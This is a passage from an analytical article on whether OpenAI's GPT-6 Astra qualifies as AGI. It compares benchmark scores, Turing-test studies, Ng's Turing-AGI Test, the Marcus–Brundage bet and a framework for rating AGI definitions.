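Evidence from earlier models is weak for a different reason. A newer model is usually more capable, but its developer may also have trained it to behave differently. If it has been trained to be more open about being an AI, for instance, it could do worse on a test that rewards passing for a person.

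A machine passes the Lovelace Test, proposed by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, if it creates something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. This made sense for programs with hand-written rules. But the designers of a large language model can't explain most of its outputs in detail, including the bad ones, so their failure to explain a poem would be weak evidence that the model is creative.

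### From 98% in mathematics to 41% in office work

Astra's direct results vary widely between tests. The table gives some of the scores OpenAI published for Astra, alongside those of OpenAI's previous model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 73.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
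| Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | – | 63.6% |
| AutomationBench (office processes) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (combined score) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 63.1 |

吴 concludes that Astra can match or beat people when the rules are clear and the answers can be checked, but often fails when a task is long and its goal is vague. The contrast between FrontierMath and AutomationBench fits this explanation, but Humanity's Last Exam fits less well, because its questions have definite answers and Astra still got more than 40% of them wrong.

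The percentages from different tests also aren't on a common scale. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench was the highest score on that test in OpenAI's table and more than twice Sol's, but the table gives no human scores, so 41.4% might be poor or excellent by human standards. The low scores do show that Astra had plenty of room to improve at some kinds of computer work, and anyone who claims that it can do most such work would have to explain them.

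On the combined index, Astra scored below Opus 5 and two other Claude models. If a high total on ordinary benchmarks were the test of AGI, then AGI had either arrived before Astra or not arrived yet.

Astra's reliability was also uneven. 虎嗅网 reports that it could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but for only 70 minutes at 80%. METR found a similar drop for Claude Opus 4.6.

### A proof by another model

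Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. However, the AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof. Astra then formalized the proof (translated it into a language that a computer can check) and verified the result.

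The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not that Astra could have found the proof. A claim of general intelligence is a claim that one system has many abilities. If the achievements of separate systems could be added together, a company could claim general intelligence for a collection made up of a chess program, a translation program and AlphaFold.

Astra deserves credit for the formalization. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Both results concern Astra itself and support its high FrontierMath score.

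### The Turing test

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman describes reading Turing's 1950 paper as a young programmer. Turing thought "intelligent" was too poorly defined to argue about, so he proposed a test instead. Brockman calls this very smart, but he gave no test for his own claim about AGI.

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. The judge talked to both at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. After exclusions, 1,023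 games remained.

All the language models received some background information and instructions to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with hand-written rules, served as a check that judges were paying attention. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

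| Machine | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if the share of games in which judges pick it as the human is not significantly below 50%. This rule makes small studies easier to pass, because they may miss a real difference. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 passed with the online participants at 42%, which was not significantly below 50% in 76 games, but it clearly failed with the students. With the persona, judges in both groups picked GPT-4.5 over the actual human significantly more than half the time, so a shortage of data can't explain its success.

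Adding a few lines about slang to GPT-4.5's prompt doubled the share of games in which judges took it for the human, without making it any more intelligent. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who noticed that one witness didn't know something any AI should know. To pass, a model therefore has to hide much of what it can do.

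A machine that passes the test can stand in for a stranger in a short text conversation. That matters for fraud and for some jobs, but it is little evidence that the machine could learn a new skill or finish a week's work. The study is easy to repeat because Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, published the conversations and put a version of the game online.

Their results also show why the society's evidence from earlier GPT models doesn't automatically apply to Astra. GPT-4o belongs to the same family as GPT-4.5, but with the basic prompt it did no better than ELIZA.

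### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) keeps the judge from the Turing test but replaces the conversation with work. Ng notes that imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test competition.

In the Turing-AGI Test, the judge designs several days of work for someone at a computer with a web browser and video calls. The judge might train the worker as a call-centre operator, then have them take calls and receive feedback. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. Neither the AI nor the person knows beforehand what the job will be.

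The main advantage is secrecy, since developers can't tune a model to a job they haven't seen. The training period also tests learning on the job, which GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't test.

But one job is a small sample. A system that could do 80% of the jobs judges might think of would pass one test four times out of five, and five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Ng doesn't specify how many jobs or judges would be enough, though he describes AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

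The test would also be hard to repeat, since each trial takes days of a judge's time and a skilled worker's. A second judge would set a different job, and the first job is no longer secret once developers know about it. Two teams could follow Ng's instructions exactly and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A competition with many judges would reduce that problem, and Ng would welcome one even if every system failed, because he thinks it would deflate exaggerated claims.

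### Ten tasks and a bet

After Huang's post, Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In December 2024, the two bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. They agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

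| Who could be expected to do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; understand a new novel in the same way; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
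| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The threshold is far above ordinary human ability. A typical adult would manage four of the tasks, and a lawyer who was also a superb programmer might manage six. A system that did all six would still need two from the last row, so it would have to produce at least one book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and points out that Marcus had already helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult. The complaint is fair if failing the bet is meant to prove that a system isn't AGI. Passing would be impressive evidence of breadth, but not of physical ability. Marcus and Brundage left out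 physical tasks because they did not want the result to depend on progress in robotics.

The rules also let developers adapt a system to each task, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, though the ten tasks shouldn't need ten completely separate systems. Chollet would say that some of the skill then comes from the developers' spending and work.

A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide the bet, taking as many months as it needs. Another panel might disagree with it about which novels deserve a Pulitzer. The proof task is the easiest to repeat, because a computer can check the translations. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that the system must succeed on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeded on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time.

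Astra's formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to that task, but it is one proof rather than 20. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is relevant to the video-game task but doesn't settle it, because the ARC games are turn-based grid puzzles, unlike most commercial games. This evidence was not enough to decide the bet in September 2026.

### Judging the definitions

Each of these tests comes with its own idea of what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper from June 2026, evaluates the definitions themselves. Its framework, DAF-AGI, asks how well a definition could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. It rates each one low, partial or high on five criteria:

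1. **Testability.** Could competent people agree on whether a system has met it?
2. **Generality.** Does it require breadth across different areas, fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for?
3. **Autonomy.** Does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
4. **Comparison.** Does it specify the standard, such as which humans the system has to match?
5. **Stability.** Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

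| What the definition measures | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance than people on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of performance and generality (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
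| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The framework doesn't combine its ratings into a total, because a total would hide the differences between them. A sixth criterion is an unrated audit that records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules.

The paper then tests the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that only the first definition could support the claim. The learning and mental-ability definitions did not, and such systems ranked as "Emerging" on Google DeepMind's levels. The economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The claim sounds convincing partly because it takes the well-educated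 adult as its standard from a definition that requires breadth, but counts only the tasks on which AI does better.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows why the audit matters. Under the terms from 2019, OpenAI reportedly decided when AGI had arrived, and some of Microsoft's rights depended on that decision. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. In April 2026 they amended the contract so that their remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones. These changes are the background to Brockman's answer at the briefing. By September 2026, OpenAI could use "Welcome to the AGI era" as a slogan without putting the claim before the panel.

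The September claims were weak by the standards of the audit. OpenAI's president assessed the company's own product, one of its chip suppliers agreed, and neither gave a rule that an outsider could apply. The ARC Prize Foundation also writes and certifies its own test, but it published the test first and was not selling a model.

Some of the ratings look too high. Chollet's definition gets "high" for testability because it comes with a concrete benchmark. Yet when Astra almost completed that benchmark, the Foundation said this did not prove AGI, and nobody has specified a result that would. The definition based on mental abilities also gets "high", although many of its points depend on a grader's opinion.

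One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned all the ratings. The paper acknowledges this and says independent raters still have to try the framework. It also cites a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 as a reason learning tests did not support the claim, but OpenAI now reports 95.0% for Astra. The old score is therefore no longer evidence against a new system, though the ratings of the definitions don't depend on it.

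### A bad concept or a blurred border

People who accept the same scores for Astra still disagree about whether it is AGI. One explanation is that AGI is a poor scientific concept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares it to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms from politics, art and morality that competent people never stop arguing about, because using them means judging as well as describing. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports similar doubts from Australian specialists, including Rebecca Johnson, who thinks AGI lacks a stable definition. According to 吴, OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, called the term extremely vague shortly before the launch.

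The other explanation is that AGI is a usable concept with a blurred border, like "adult" or "tall". Nobody thinks a pocket calculator is generally intelligent, and almost everyone would accept a system that passed every test on the AGI Society's list. People disagree about Astra because it lies between the two. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term, told Musser that the human level is an arbitrary point. 吴 cites a prediction by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that AGI will blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point afterwards.

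虎嗅网 argues that the dispute itself shows AGI has not arrived, since a system that had achieved AGI would end the argument. This reasoning works only if everyone defines AGI the same way. If the definitions measure different things, people could keep disagreeing however capable the systems became.

If the border is merely blurred, verdicts should converge as models improve, and some are converging. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, and few people would now cite its games as something AI can't do.

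Other disagreements would remain however much scores improved, even if a model scored perfectly on AutomationBench. Joscha Bach, for example, objects to systems that must first train on the whole internet. A model that could do every office job, but only after such training, would satisfy much of OpenAI's charter and still fail Bach's requirement.
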